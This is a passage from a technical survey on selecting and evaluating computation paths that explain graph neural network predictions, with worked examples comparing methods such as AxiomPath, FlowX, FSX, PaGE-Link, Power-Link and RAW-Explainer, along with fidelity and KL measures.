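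The optimal weights can be unique even when this condition fails. The five-path example has three classes, but its optimal weights are unique because the budget is too small to reach the new prediction. They are also unique when every path pushes a two-class prediction in the same direction, as long as the budget is too small to reach the target and no two contributions are equal.

### How many weights need to be fractional

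Ties can also help improve the rounding. We can show that at least one optimal solution has at most c fractional weights, where c is the number of classes. This argument is also our own.

We start from any optimal solution. To keep the distribution the same, we preserve c − 1 differences between logits, and to stay within the budget, we preserve the sum of the weights. This gives c linear equations. If more than c weights are fractional, we can change them together while still satisfying all c equations. We continue this change until one of the weights reaches 0 or 1, then hold it there. The solution is still optimal and has at least one fewer fractional weight. We repeat this until at most c fractional weights remain.

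In the redundancy example, this procedure turns the four weights of 1/2 into 0s and 1s and selects one path of each kind, so no rounding is needed. In the two-class example with 10, −9 and 1, two fractional weights remain. There cannot be only one, because the weights must sum to a whole number.

The result limits how much rounding can change. On PubMed, which has three classes, an optimal solution exists with at most three fractional weights. With a budget of 10, at least eight paths then have a weight of 1, and rounding determines at most two of the selected paths. There are at most three ways to choose these, so a program can try them all. With a budget of one or two, rounding may determine the whole explanation, as in the example with the 10 and the 1.

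Rounding even a few weights can change the prediction a lot if one of those paths has a large contribution. The five-path example also shows that a path with a weight of 1 may not belong in the best set. In that example, trying all roundings of the fractional weights would still select (K,L,J) and (J,L,J). The procedure removes errors caused by unnecessary fractions, but finding the best set may still require swaps or an exact search.

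### The geometric interpretation

Liu and colleagues later gave the method a geometric interpretation. The probabilities of c classes must add up to 1, so only c − 1 of them are independent, and the possible predictions form a curved surface (a manifold) with c − 1 dimensions. The contributions of the paths serve as coordinates for points on this surface. With m paths and c classes, each point has m × c coordinates, so the five-path example uses 15 numbers to describe a two-dimensional surface.

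A change in prediction from Pr(G0) to Pr(G1) is a curve between these two points on the surface. We could follow it by scaling all contributions up together, by scaling each entry of the contribution table separately, or by giving each path its own weight. Liu and colleagues weight the paths because they want a curve that depends on only a few of them. They note that points on the curve need not correspond to any actual graph. For example, giving a path a weight of 0.37 may give a prediction that no input graph produces.

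Distances on the surface come from the Fisher information matrix, which measures how quickly a distribution changes as its parameters change. If the parameters are the logits, its entries are Pr_j · (1 − Pr_j) on the diagonal and −Pr_j · Pr_k elsewhere. For a small change δ in the logits, with I as the matrix at Pr(G1), the KL divergence is approximately

½ · δᵀ · I · δ.

The paper's main text omits the ½, but the appendix includes it. Under this formula, the size of a logit change is a poor measure of its effect because the effect also depends on the class probabilities. A small change in one class's logit alone affects the divergence about 25 times as much when that class has a probability of 0.5 as when it has a probability of 0.99.

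The approximation is accurate only for small changes. For the full change of (2, 0, −2) in the example, it gives 0.85, while the true divergence is 1.15. For a tenth of that change, it gives 0.0085, and the true value is 0.0090.

The Fisher matrix is not positive definite for either the logits or the path contributions, although Liu and colleagues say it is. Some changes in these coordinates leave the distribution unchanged. The matrix for the logits equals the matrix of derivatives of softmax, and *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (2020) proves that this matrix assigns zero length to a change that raises all logits equally. In the 15 path coordinates of the example, 13 independent directions have zero length. For instance, moving part of a contribution from one path to another leaves the logits unchanged. Because different path contributions can give the same prediction, ties among the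 weights are also possible.

The geometry adds little to the algorithm. AxiomPath-Convex never computes the Fisher matrix, and it solves for one set of weights instead of a series of weights along a curve. The 2022 paper has the same objective without any geometry. Liu and colleagues argue that the geometric view justifies KL divergence as a measure of faithfulness. The view does support comparing distributions rather than raw contributions, but it does not single out KL divergence, because other measures, including KL with its arguments swapped, have the same local approximation up to a constant factor. Convexity is a better reason to prefer the version of KL they use.

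### Rankings that approximate the objective

Without its log-sum-exp term, F is a weighted sum of separate path scores, so AxiomPath-Linear only ranks paths by Σ_j Pr_j(G1) · C_{p,j}. Sorting these scores selects the same paths as the linear programme that Liu and colleagues solve.

Like AxiomPath-Topk, this ranking gives a path a higher score for adding the same amount to every logit, even though this doesn't change the softmax output. In the earlier example with logits (1, 2, 3) on G0, suppose one path adds (2, 0, −1) and produces exactly the new prediction. It scores only 0.94, while a path that adds (3, 3, 3) scores 3.

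A better ranking comes from keeping both terms and asking how fast the divergence falls when we begin to add a path. Gao and Pavel (2017), in *On the Properties of the Softmax Function*, show that softmax is the gradient of log-sum-exp. When all weights are zero, the rate at which the divergence falls as x_p increases is therefore

Σ_j [Pr_j(G1) − Pr_j(G0)] · C_{p,j}.

This score weights a path's contribution to each class by the change in that class's probability. These changes add up to zero, so a path that adds (3, 3, 3) scores 0. In the same example, the path that adds (2, 0, −1) scores 1.43. The score takes no more computation than AxiomPath-Linear and corrects that method's main fault. We derived it from the objective, and Liu and colleagues do not include it among their baselines. When there are two classes and the predicted class changes, it ranks paths in the same order as their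 DeepLIFT baseline. With more classes, it also accounts for classes that are neither the old prediction nor the new one.

The same formula shows what the convex optimisation adds to a ranking. At any other set of weights, the corresponding score is

Σ_j [Pr_j(G1) − Pr_j(x)] · C_{p,j}.

Pr(x) and the scores change with the weights. At the optimum, paths with a weight of 1 score at or above some threshold, paths with a weight of 0 score at or below it, and paths with fractional weights score exactly at it. The optimal weights thus amount to a ranking that takes the rest of the selection into account. The table below gives the scores for the five-path example.

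| Path | AxiomPath-Linear | Gradient at zero weights | Gradient at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (J,I,J) | 1.51 | 0 | 0.26 |
| (J,K,J) | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| (L,K,J) | −0.80 | 0.29 | −0.04 |
| (J,L,J) | −0.12 | 1.09 | 0.26 |
| (K,L,J) | −0.15 | 0.63 | 0.27 |

AxiomPath-Linear selects (J,I,J) and (J,K,J), the same poor pair as AxiomPath-Topk. The gradient at zero weights selects (J,L,J) and (K,L,J), which leave 0.42. AxiomPath-Convex also selects this second pair after rounding, so solving the full problem does no better than the simple score in this case. The score of (J,I,J) rises from 0 to 0.26 at the optimum because the other two paths have lowered the third class by then. The higher score reflects that (J,I,J) has become useful, but rounding discards the path.

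Ranking paths by the gradient at zero weights still has the limits of any method that scores each path separately. In the two-class example with a target of 2, it selects the 10.

### A similar relaxation for nodes

*Distill n' Explain* (Pereira, Nascimento et al., 2023) applies a similar relaxation to nodes. Its method, DnX, first trains a simple linear GNN to imitate the predictions of the model being explained. The linear GNN has no ReLU, so its logits for a node are an exact sum of contributions from other nodes. Each contribution combines all the computation paths that start at the same node, so the explanation is shorter but no longer shows the routes or the timing.

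To choose the nodes, Pereira and colleagues start with a binary mask that keeps or removes each node's features, and they minimise the squared distance between the masked and original logits. Keeping every node reduces this distance to zero but is useless as an explanation, so they replace the mask's zeros and ones with non-negative weights that add up to 1. This change rules out that solution and makes the problem convex.

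This problem differs from the path problem with a budget of one only in the distance it minimises, and it can have the same ties. If three nodes contribute 10, −9 and 1 to a single logit of 2, the weights (1/9, 0, 8/9) and (11/19, 8/19, 0) both match the logit exactly but rank the nodes differently. Pereira and colleagues prove only that the problem is convex and say that gradient methods reach global optima. Unlike Liu and colleagues, they do not claim that the optimum is unique. In practice, they compute the weights as the softmax of unconstrained numbers. The objective is convex in the weights but not necessarily in those numbers.

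Another drawback of fixing the sum at 1 is that the masked logits are a weighted average of the nodes' contributions, while the target is their sum. If three nodes contribute 3, 2 and 1 to a logit of 6, the closest average is 3, so the first node gets all the weight and the solution does not show whether the second node matters more than the third. A budget of n lets AxiomPath-Convex give full weight to several paths, so it can show that more than one is needed.

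Unlike KL divergence, the squared distance also treats a shift of all logits by the same amount as an error.

FastDnX, a faster version of DnX, skips the optimisation and ranks each node by the dot product of its contribution vector and the total logit vector without the bias. Up to a factor of 2, this is the rate at which the squared distance falls as the node starts to be added to an empty mask. FastDnX therefore relates to DnX as ranking by the gradient at zero weights relates to AxiomPath-Convex. Pereira and colleagues report that it runs up to 65,000 times faster than GNNExplainer.

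Both versions explain the linear model, which may compute its predictions differently from the original GNN. Pereira and colleagues prove an upper bound on how unfaithful an explanation can be to the GNN. This bound equals the bound for the linear model plus twice the linear model's largest error in imitating the GNN. It concerns only outputs, so it does not show that the GNN sends information along the same paths.

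## Selection by learned masks and by path search

AxiomPath-Convex relies on completeness, which does not hold for every model. Other methods avoid this requirement by removing or weakening parts of the network and computing scores from how the prediction changes. Some score computation paths, while others learn a weight for each edge of the input graph and then search for a chain of heavily weighted edges.

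### Scoring paths by removing layer edges

FlowX (Gui and colleagues) treats paths as players in a cooperative game and estimates their Shapley values. A path's Shapley value is its average effect when paths are added in random order. Computing it would require running the GNN with and without that path, but we can't remove a single path on its own. The smallest part we can switch off is a layer edge, which removes every path that uses it.

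FlowX therefore removes layer edges. In each round, it puts all of them in random order and removes them one at a time until none remain. After each removal, it records how far the prediction fell and divides the fall equally among the paths that just disappeared. Each path disappears once per round, so it gets one share each time. Gui and colleagues use 50 rounds.

The equal division affects the scores even in a network where ReLU has no effect. In the first version of the three-node example, with features 1, 2 and 3, J's output is 9. If a round starts by removing the second-layer edge from K to J, the output falls to 3, and the three paths through K get 2 each, although they contribute 1, 2 and 3. If the round starts with the first-layer edge from L to K instead, only (L,K,J) disappears, and this path gets its full contribution of 3. We can average the shares over every possible removal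 order, counting only paths that end at J.

| Path | Exact contribution | Average share |
|---|---|---|
| (J,J,J) | 1 | 1.17 |
| (J,K,J) | 1 | 1.38 |
| (K,J,J) | 2 | 1.83 |
| (K,K,J) | 2 | 2.00 |
| (L,K,J) | 3 | 2.63 |

Before rounding, both columns add up to 9. A true Shapley value would equal the exact contribution here, because the output is a plain sum over paths. The shares are closer together because part of each path's contribution goes to the paths that share a layer edge with it. The effect is stronger when contributions have opposite signs. If two paths in a two-layer model contribute 10 and −9 and share their last layer edge, their average shares are 6.83 and −5.83.

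### Training the path scores

FlowX does not average the shares straight away. For each path it keeps a list with one entry per removal step, since a removal from a nearly intact network may matter more or less than a removal when little is left. The final score of path p is

s_p = Σ_j w_j · s_{p,j},

where s_{p,j} is the average share that p received in the rounds where it disappeared at step j. Training changes only the weights w_j, which all paths in the graph share. It can make early removals count for more than late ones, but it cannot raise the score of one path on its own.

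To train the weights, FlowX adds up the scores of all paths that use each layer edge. It then normalises the sums and converts them into a mask with values between 0 and 1, adding random noise that pushes them towards 0 or 1. The training goal depends on the kind of explanation the user wants. FlowX-nec identifies parts that are necessary for the prediction, so it weakens the layer edges with high mask values and is trained to lower the probability of the predicted class. FlowX-suf identifies parts that are sufficient for the prediction, so it weakens the layer edges with low mask values and is trained to keep that probability high.

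Either version could reach its goal trivially, by marking every layer edge as important. Gui and colleagues prevent this with a penalty that depends on ρ, the share of layer edges that the explanation should keep:

Σ_m [m · ln(m/ρ) + (1 − m) · ln((1 − m)/(1 − ρ))].

The sum runs over the mask values m. The penalty is zero when every value equals ρ, so a value moves towards 0 or 1 only if this helps the prediction goal enough to outweigh the penalty. Gui and colleagues added the noise and the penalty because simpler training often gave worse explanations than the untrained scores.

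### What the FlowX experiments measured

A user can rank the trained scores and read the top n paths. But in most of their experiments, Gui and colleagues summed the path scores into one score for each edge of the input graph. This let them compare FlowX with ten other methods, most of which do not score paths, but the results concern selected edges rather than selected paths.

Gui and colleagues used nine datasets, including molecules, sentences and synthetic graphs, and two common measures. Fidelity+ is the fall in the predicted class's probability after removing the selected edges, and Fidelity− is the fall after removing everything else. They report that FlowX-nec had clearly higher Fidelity+ than the other methods at every explanation size. FlowX-suf had lower Fidelity− than most methods on nearly all datasets. On sentences, RC-Explainer, which builds its explanation edge by edge, did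 better. Gui and colleagues suggest that one or two keywords are often enough to determine a sentence's sentiment, which favours a method that searches small explanations thoroughly.

One experiment did test paths directly. Gui and colleagues generated road maps with 20 intersections and 19 roads, in which streams of cars and bicycles cross a congested intersection. Each map has three true streams, two of one kind and one of the other, and the GNN predicts which kind is more numerous. The researchers measured what share of its ranked items each method had to include, starting from the top, to cover all three streams. The path-based methods needed a smaller share than the edge-based ones.

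That measure favours paths even when both rankings are perfect. Such a map has 38 edges, counting both directions, but a three-layer model with self-loops has at least 488 paths on it. If the three streams use six edges, a perfect edge ranking must include 6 of 38, or 16%. A perfect path ranking that lists one path per stream must include 3 of 488, or 0.6%. The earlier argument about the crossroads is better evidence for paths, and it doesn't depend on an experiment.

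Gui and colleagues also tried to isolate the benefit of paths with FlowMask, which gives each path its own trainable score and otherwise uses GNNExplainer's training objective. FlowMask had clearly better Fidelity+ than GNNExplainer on seven of the nine datasets and better Fidelity− on six. However, FlowMask sums its path scores into a mask on layer edges before running the GNN, so a method that learned one weight per layer edge could produce every mask that FlowMask can. The gain may therefore come from having separate weights for each layer, which GNNExplainer lacks, rather than from using paths.

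### FSX: from sensitive messages to a subgraph

FlowX runs the model many times. For a road map with self-loops, a three-layer GNN has 174 layer edges, so 50 rounds take 8,700 runs, although a graphics processor can do many of them at once. *FSX* reduces this work by removing each layer edge only once and then examining a small part of the graph. In FSX, "message flow" means a message on one layer edge rather than a whole path.

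FSX first multiplies one message by a factor below 1, leaves the others unchanged, and records the absolute change in the target class's logit. It repeats this for every layer edge. The paper describes this stage as a single forward pass, but its algorithm runs the modified model once per layer edge, which would be 174 runs for the road map.

FSX then keeps the K most sensitive layer edges, with K set to 20% of the total in the experiments. These edges and their endpoints form a subgraph of the input graph. If FSX selects an edge in several layers, it adds up the edge's sensitivities to get one weight.

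In the second stage, the nodes of this subgraph become the players of a game. The value of a group of nodes S is

ν(S) = g(I(S)) · f(G[S]),

where f(G[S]) is the model's output for the target class when only the nodes in S remain, and I(S) is the total weight of the edges inside S. The function g is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, so a group counts for more if it contains many of the sensitive edges. FSX adds the nodes in 100 random orders and averages what each node adds to the value. It gives more weight to additions that produce a group with a high g. This second use of g means that the node scores, unlike Shapley values, need not add up to the value of the full group.

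For the road map, the game takes at most 2,000 further runs, each on a small subgraph, so FSX needs about a quarter as many runs as FlowX. In tests with a three-layer GNN on two datasets of molecules and two of sentences, *FSX* reports higher Fidelity+ than FlowX, GNNExplainer and two other methods, lower Fidelity− on most datasets, and much shorter running times. These tests remove or keep whole nodes, so they don't evaluate paths directly. FlowX's path scores must be converted into node scores before the comparison.

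FSX stops too early to select complete paths. If it sets each message to zero in turn in the earlier three-node example with features 1, 2 and 3, the second-layer edge from K to J has a sensitivity of 6. The second-layer self-loop of J and the first-layer edge from L to K each have a sensitivity of 3, and no other layer edge exceeds 2. If we keep the top three, two of them form the path (L,K,J), but no selected first-layer edge leads to J's self-loop. FSX then discards the layers and reports scores for J, K and L.

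### Turning an edge mask into a path

GNNExplainer learns a mask that gives each edge of the input graph a weight between 0 and 1. It optimises the mask to preserve the prediction, with penalties that favour small masks and weights near 0 or 1. The resulting set of important edges may not be connected.

In *Path-based Explanation for Knowledge Graph Completion*, Chang, Ye and colleagues (2024) used this mask to select paths so that they could compare it with methods that return paths. They set each edge's length to the inverse of its weight and ran Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest path between two nodes. The same step works for any method that scores edges.

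The choice of cost can change the selected path. *PaGE-Link* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the negative logarithm of the weight as part of its cost, which favours the route with the largest product of weights. Suppose one route has two edges with weights of 0.5 and another has edges with weights of 0.9 and 0.3. With inverse weights, the first route is selected because it costs 4 and the second costs 4.44. With logarithms, the second is selected because its product is 0.27 and the first's is 0.25. GNNExplainer's training gives no reason to prefer either cost.

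Converting a mask into a path also cannot add information that the mask lacks. GNNExplainer gives an edge the same weight in every layer, so it cannot distinguish (K,J,J) from (K,K,J). It also learns the weights for all edges together, so the model may not have sent anything important along a chain of edges with high weights. In the example of the congested crossroads, both roads in and both roads out may have high weights. Dijkstra's algorithm will then connect one road in to one road out whether or not any traffic took that route. Because the weights are never negative, the selected path cannot show that a message lowered the output.

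### How computation paths collapse into input-graph paths

Dijkstra's algorithm returns a path in the input graph but does not assign a layer to each step. The second version of the three-node example, with features −1, 3 and −1, shows how this affects a selection. Adding the edge J–K raises J's output by 3, and the four altered paths have the DeepLIFT contributions given earlier.

| Input-graph path | Computation paths | Contributions | Total |
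|---|---|---|---|
| K to J | (K,J,J), (K,K,J) | 2, 3 | 5 |
| L to K to J | (L,K,J) | −1 | −1 |
| None | (J,K,J) | −1 | −1 |

Here (K,J,J) and (K,K,J) merge, and (J,K,J) has no counterpart, because it returns to its starting node and a shortest-path search never does that.

If we can select only one computation path, (K,K,J) matches the rise. The best single input-graph path is still K to J, but selecting it includes both of its computation paths, and their total exceeds the rise by 2. If the two contributions had been 5 and −5, they would have summed to zero, and a user would have had no reason to look at the input-graph path.

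With more layers, more computation paths collapse into the same chain of edges. In a model with T layers, a message that travels along a chain of r edges without turning back moves in r layers and stays at its current node in the other T − r. Even without counting paths that turn back, there are T!/(r!(T − r)!) ways to choose the layers in which it moves. A chain of two edges therefore corresponds to at least three computation paths in a three-layer model and six in a four-layer model.

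Many users don't need to know the layer in which information moved, so the input-graph path is enough for them. A customer who asks why a shop recommended an item, for example, wants to know that someone with similar taste bought it. The input-graph path explains the same chain more briefly, but it is a poor basis for claims about what the model computed at each layer.

### xPath: paths in graphs with several node types

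xPath, introduced in *Towards Fine-Grained Explainability for Heterogeneous Graph Neural Network*, explains the predicted label of a node by naming another node and a path along which that node influences the label. To score paths for its greedy search, it faces the same problem as FlowX: deleting an edge disturbs many paths at once. Its answer is to rewire the graph in a way that changes one path's influence, and to measure how the prediction responds. This gives each path a score of its own, which Dijkstra's algorithm on an edge mask does not. The paper's main result is that xPath gives more faithful explanations than adapted versions of earlier explainers.

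### PaGE-Link: a mask that favours connected paths

Zhang and colleagues explain predicted links, such as a paper recommended to an author. They argue that the explanation should connect the two nodes, be short, and avoid very common intermediate nodes. For example, the shared attribute "vanilla" is a better explanation than the shared category "groceries" for why someone who bought vanilla biscuits would like vanilla ice cream.

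PaGE-Link begins by repeatedly deleting nodes that have fewer than k neighbours, since dead ends cannot be part of a route. It then learns an edge mask that is trained both to preserve the prediction, as in GNNExplainer, and to form paths. In every training step, it uses the current mask to find the five shortest paths between the two nodes, then raises the weights of the edges on those paths and lowers all other edge weights. After training, it searches once more and returns as many paths as the budget allows.

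The length of an edge from node u to node v is

−ln(weight of the edge) + ln(degree of v).

The second term penalises nodes with many neighbours, and it can outweigh the mask. An edge with a weight of 0.9 that leads to a node with 50 neighbours has a length of 0.11 + 3.91 = 4.02. An edge with a weight of 0.5 that leads to a node with four neighbours has a length of 0.69 + 1.39 = 2.08. The search favours the second edge even though the first is more important to the prediction according to the mask. This may give users a more informative path, but it makes the selection depend partly on how many neighbours each node has, not only on the model.

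Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a citation graph and on a synthetic graph of users and items. They added links between pairs of nodes that already had a short connection through uncommon nodes, trained a GNN to predict these links, and treated those short connections as the correct explanations. They measured how well each mask separated the correct edges from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

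| Method | Citation graph | Users and items |
|---|---|---|
| PaGE-Link | 0.928 | 0.954 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.829 | 0.608 |
| PGExplainer | 0.586 | 0.578 |

PGExplainer trains a small network to predict the mask, so it does not have to learn a new mask for each prediction. The gap on the synthetic graph is large, but PaGE-Link has an advantage in this test because the researchers defined correct explanations as short paths through low-degree nodes, and its path search favors the same properties. A method could find many of the correct edges without using the GNN. The scores also measure the masks, not the paths that PaGE-Link returns.

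These paths also differ from the paths that messages take in the model. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who is recommended an item because it shares an attribute with one they bought. The path from the user through the bought item and the attribute to the recommended item has three edges, but the example uses only the two-hop neighbourhood available to a two-layer GNN, and no message can travel three edges in two layers. The attribute's features reach the user in two steps and the recommended item in one, and the model compares the two resulting vectors. The path in the explanation therefore joins two computation paths that start at the attribute and end at different nodes.

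### Power-Link: strengthening all short routes at once

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of a head, a relation and a tail, such as (New York, located in, North America). Knowledge-graph completion means predicting missing facts. Chang and colleagues developed Power-Link to explain such predictions, and criticise PaGE-Link for choosing its five paths too early. At the start of training the mask is close to random, so PaGE-Link may strengthen meaningless paths, which then look shorter in the next step.

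Power-Link avoids the repeated search. A small neural network scores each edge from the vectors of its own triple and the predicted triple. Power-Link puts these scores in a matrix and multiplies the head's row by that matrix l − 1 times. To the tail's entry in the resulting row, each route of length l from head to tail contributes the product of its edge scores. Dividing this entry by the number of routes and taking the l-th root gives a typical edge score for these routes. If there are two routes of two edges, one with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 and the other with 0.2 and 0.4, the entry is 0.72 + 0.08 = 0.80, the average is 0.40, and its square root is 0.63.

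Training raises this typical score for routes of up to three edges while preserving the prediction, and a penalty keeps the mask small. The program runs Dijkstra's algorithm only once, at the end. Explaining 500 predictions on FB15k-237, a graph of general facts, took 21 minutes, compared with 68 minutes for PaGE-Link.

The path goal alone does not determine which path is selected, because strengthening any path raises the typical score. An experiment by Chang and colleagues confirms that the goal of preserving the prediction contributes most to the method's results. They removed the top path from the graph and counted how often the predicted fact then fell in the model's ranking. This happened for 62.9% of one model's predictions with the full method, 59.9% without the path goal, and 16.8% without the goal of preserving the prediction.

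Power-Link's results are mixed, although Chang and colleagues claim "consistently better performance" than the other methods. They report the effect of removing one path for 15 combinations of model and dataset. Power-Link scores best in five, ties for best in six and scores below another method in four. In one of those four, the converted GNNExplainer scores 67.5% and Power-Link 55.0%. When Chang and colleagues repeated Zhang and colleagues' tests on the citation graph, Power-Link scored 0.971 and PaGE-Link 0.966. Chang and colleagues report the improvement as 0.05 in their text, but the difference in their table is 0.005.

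### What people chose

Both groups also asked people which explanation they preferred. Zhang and colleagues compared PaGE-Link with GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, and 78.79% of 340 responses were for PaGE-Link. Chang and colleagues let participants pick more than one explanation. Of 300 responses, 64.7% included Power-Link, 58.7% the converted PGExplainer, 56.7% the converted GNNExplainer and 55.0% PaGE-Link.

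PaGE-Link therefore went from a clear first place to last. The studies used different graphs and questions, but they also differed notably in how they displayed the mask methods' explanations. Zhang and colleagues showed them as loose edges, often unconnected to either node, while Chang and colleagues turned every mask into paths. The most likely explanation is that people strongly prefer connected paths to scattered edges and care much less about how a method chose the path. Neither study tested whether the chosen explanation helped anyone understand the model.

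### A successor that returns connected subgraphs

*RAW-Explainer* (Kubo, Lamichhane and Difallah, 2025) looks for a small connected subgraph rather than a strict path. It learns an edge mask that preserves the correct answer, then runs a random walk on the masked graph that returns repeatedly to the entity in the question and the model's top predicted answers. Training rewards high weights on edges between the nodes that the walk visits most, and the explanation is built from these nodes.

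They compared the method with its predecessors by giving the model only the selected edges and checking where it ranked the true answer. The score is the average of one divided by the rank, so 1 is perfect. WN18RR is a graph of relations between words.

| Method | WN18RR, 25 edges | WN18RR, 1,000 edges | FB15k-237, 25 edges | FB15k-237, 1,000 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.420 | 0.453 | 0.156 | 0.139 |
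| PaGE-Link | 0.428 | 0.441 | 0.149 | 0.151 |
| Power-Link | 0.457 | 0.439 | 0.154 | 0.157 |
| Random walk without a mask | 0.384 | 0.515 | 0.013 | 0.180 |
| RAW-Explainer | 0.455 | 0.521 | 0.117 | 0.299 |

With 25 edges, Power-Link did about as well as RAW-Explainer on WN18RR and better on FB15k-237, while RAW-Explainer did better on two other graphs. RAW-Explainer's large advantage at 1,000 edges matters little to a human reader, for whom 25 edges is already a lot to read. The comparison at 1,000 edges is also not quite fair, because Kubo and colleagues stopped each path search after three seconds, which they acknowledge can keep PaGE-Link from using its whole budget.

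The learned mask may also contribute little to RAW-Explainer's performance. When Kubo and colleagues ran the plain random walk with the same settings as RAW-Explainer, it scored almost the same on WN18RR, with 0.457 at 25 edges and 0.521 at 1,000. The plain walk still starts from the model's top predictions, but it ignores everything else about how the model reached them.

Running times also depended heavily on the setting. Power-Link took 9,577 minutes to explain the test questions of FB15k-237, PaGE-Link took 940 and RAW-Explainer took 128. Chang and colleagues, using a different model on the same graph, had found Power-Link faster than PaGE-Link.

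This test checks the rank of the true answer, so a subgraph can score well by correcting the model's mistake. On WN18RR, Kubo and colleagues also measured how closely the selected edges reproduced the rank that the model gave the true answer on the full graph. RAW-Explainer came closest with up to 100 edges, and PaGE-Link came closest with 300 or more.

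## Measuring whether the selected paths are faithful

A selected set of paths is faithful if it accounts for what the model computed, whether or not the model's answer was correct. Researchers test this in two ways. A sufficiency test keeps only the selected paths and checks whether the model still makes the same prediction. A necessity test removes only the selected paths and checks whether the prediction changes.

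### Fidelity on a fixed graph

For a single graph, the usual scores go by the name of fidelity. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, define them for explanations that are subgraphs:

Fid₊ = E[P(Y) − P₊(Y)], Fid₋ = E[P(Y) − P₋(Y)], Fid_Δ = Fid₊ − Fid₋.

Here P(Y) is the probability of class Y on the whole graph, P₊(Y) is its probability after we delete the explanation, and P₋(Y) is its probability on the explanation alone. E is the average over many graphs. A good explanation has a high Fid₊ and a low Fid₋. If a class has a probability of 0.90 on the whole graph, 0.30 without the explanation and 0.85 on the explanation alone, Fid₊ is 0.60, Fid₋ is 0.05 and Fid_Δ is 0.55. To score paths instead of subgraphs, we delete or keep the messages that travel along those paths.

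The two tests can give conflicting results when a model has more evidence than it needs. In the earlier example of redundant paths, one path gives a class a probability of 0.953, and a second raises it only to 0.998. If the model has just these two paths, an explanation that contains only the first has a Fid₋ and a Fid₊ of 0.045. This is nearly perfect for Fid₋ but very poor for Fid₊, because the other path still supports the prediction. The keywords that decide a sentence's sentiment may also be redundant, since Gui and colleagues suggest that many words must be removed before the prediction changes. Fid₋ therefore suits a user who wants one adequate reason, while Fid₊ suits a user who wants everything the model relied on.

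Published fidelity scores also differ in how they measure a change in the prediction. Some use accuracy instead of probability, so in a two-class problem a fall in the predicted class's probability from 0.99 to 0.51 counts as no change. *GInX-Eval* (2023) takes the absolute value of the difference. If an explanation alone raises the probability from 0.70 to 0.95, the signed Fid₋ is −0.25, which looks better than a perfect 0. The absolute version gives 0.25, which is better for measuring faithfulness because it counts the model's added confidence as an error.

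Both papers measure faithfulness using the probability of the true class. When the model misclassifies a graph, this is not the class it predicted, so a user who wants to understand the mistake needs the probability of the predicted class instead.

### Two measures for a changed graph

When a graph changes from G0 to G1, there are two predictions to compare with. Liu and colleagues add the selected paths S to the computation on G0 and measure how close the prediction comes to the one on G1. They also remove S from the computation on G1 and measure how close the prediction comes to the one on G0:

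KL⁻ = KL(Pr(G1) ‖ Pr(G0 + S)), KL⁺ = KL(Pr(G0) ‖ Pr(G1 − S)).

Lower is better for both. KL⁺ is stricter than Fid₊ because it improves only if a removal brings back the old prediction, whereas Fid₊ improves whenever a class's probability falls, regardless of which other classes gain it.

We can apply both measures to the earlier example, in which five altered paths change the logits from (1, 2, 3) to (3, 2, 1), by adding or subtracting the contributions of each pair.

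| Selected paths | KL⁻ | KL⁺ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| (J,I,J) and (J,L,J) | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| (K,L,J) and (J,L,J) | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| (J,I,J) and (J,K,J) | 1.25 | 1.83 |

Of the ten possible pairs, the pair (J,I,J) and (J,L,J) has the lowest KL⁻, but the pair (K,L,J) and (J,L,J) has the lowest KL⁺. Which pair is most faithful therefore depends on the measure used.

The measures disagree even though both depend on R, the sum of the contributions that S leaves out. By completeness, adding S to G0 gives the logits z(G1) − R, and removing S from G1 gives z(G0) + R. KL⁻ measures how much R matters to the prediction on G1, and KL⁺ measures how much it matters to the prediction on G0. For (K,L,J) and (J,L,J), R is (2, 0, 1). Leaving out the 2 does more harm on G1, where the first class should have a probability of 0.67, than adding it does on G0, where that class starts at 0.09.

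### Subtracting contributions or rerunning the model

The figures in the table are calculated by assuming that removing a path subtracts exactly its contribution. A ReLU can make this assumption false. In the three-node example with features −1, 3 and −1, J's output rises from 0 to 3, and (K,K,J) contributes 3. Subtracting this contribution returns the output to 0, so the path seems to account for the whole change.

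Now suppose we rerun the model on G1 without the message from K to itself in layer 1. K's layer-1 value falls to −2, which the ReLU sets to zero. J still has a layer-1 value of 2, which it passes to itself, so its output is 2. If we apply a sigmoid to the output, KL⁺ is 0 by subtraction and 0.43 by rerunning, compared with 0.86 when we remove nothing.

Subtraction tests the choice of paths but assumes that their contributions are correct. Rerunning the model tests both, so it is more informative. It is also harder, because paths share edges and, as Gui and colleagues point out, a GNN has no mechanism for turning off each path separately.

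### Plus and minus signs

Researchers do not agree on what the signs mean. In their 2022 paper, Liu and colleagues gave the removal test a minus sign:

Fidelity⁻_KL = KL(Pr(G1 − S) ‖ Pr(G0)) / KL(Pr(G1) ‖ Pr(G0)).

The ratio is 1 if we remove nothing and 0 if we remove every altered path. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes gradual versions of both tests. Its Fidelity+ starts from an empty input and adds the highest-scoring features one after another. Its Fidelity− removes edges in order of importance. These versions test a whole ranking instead of one selection.

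| Source | Test with a plus sign | Test with a minus sign |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, Gui and colleagues | Remove; a large fall is good | Keep only the selection; a small fall is good |
| Liu and colleagues, 2022 | None | Remove; a low ratio is good |
| Liu and colleagues, later paper | Remove; a low divergence is good | Add to G0; a low divergence is good |
| *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* | Add gradually; a fast rise is good | Remove gradually; a fast fall is good |

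The two removal measures of Liu and colleagues also take the distributions in opposite orders, which can change whether a selection scores better than removing nothing. For (J,I,J) and (J,K,J), the 2022 ratio is 0.89, slightly better than removing nothing, but KL⁺ is 1.83, much worse than the 1.15 for removing nothing. With these two paths removed from G1, the third class has a probability of 0.03, compared with 0.67 on G0. KL⁺ weights this difference by 0.67, and the 2022 measure weights it by only 0.03.

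In 2022, Liu and colleagues divided the divergence by the total change in the prediction, to make nodes comparable when some predictions change far more than others. This ratio becomes unstable when the total change is small. Their later paper reports the divergence undivided and includes every target whose prediction changed by more than 0.001 in divergence, which in a two-class problem is roughly a shift from 0.50 to 0.52. An average over many predictions that barely changed can be low even for a method that selects badly, so readers should compare KL⁺ with its value when nothing is removed.

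### Why the measures use the whole distribution

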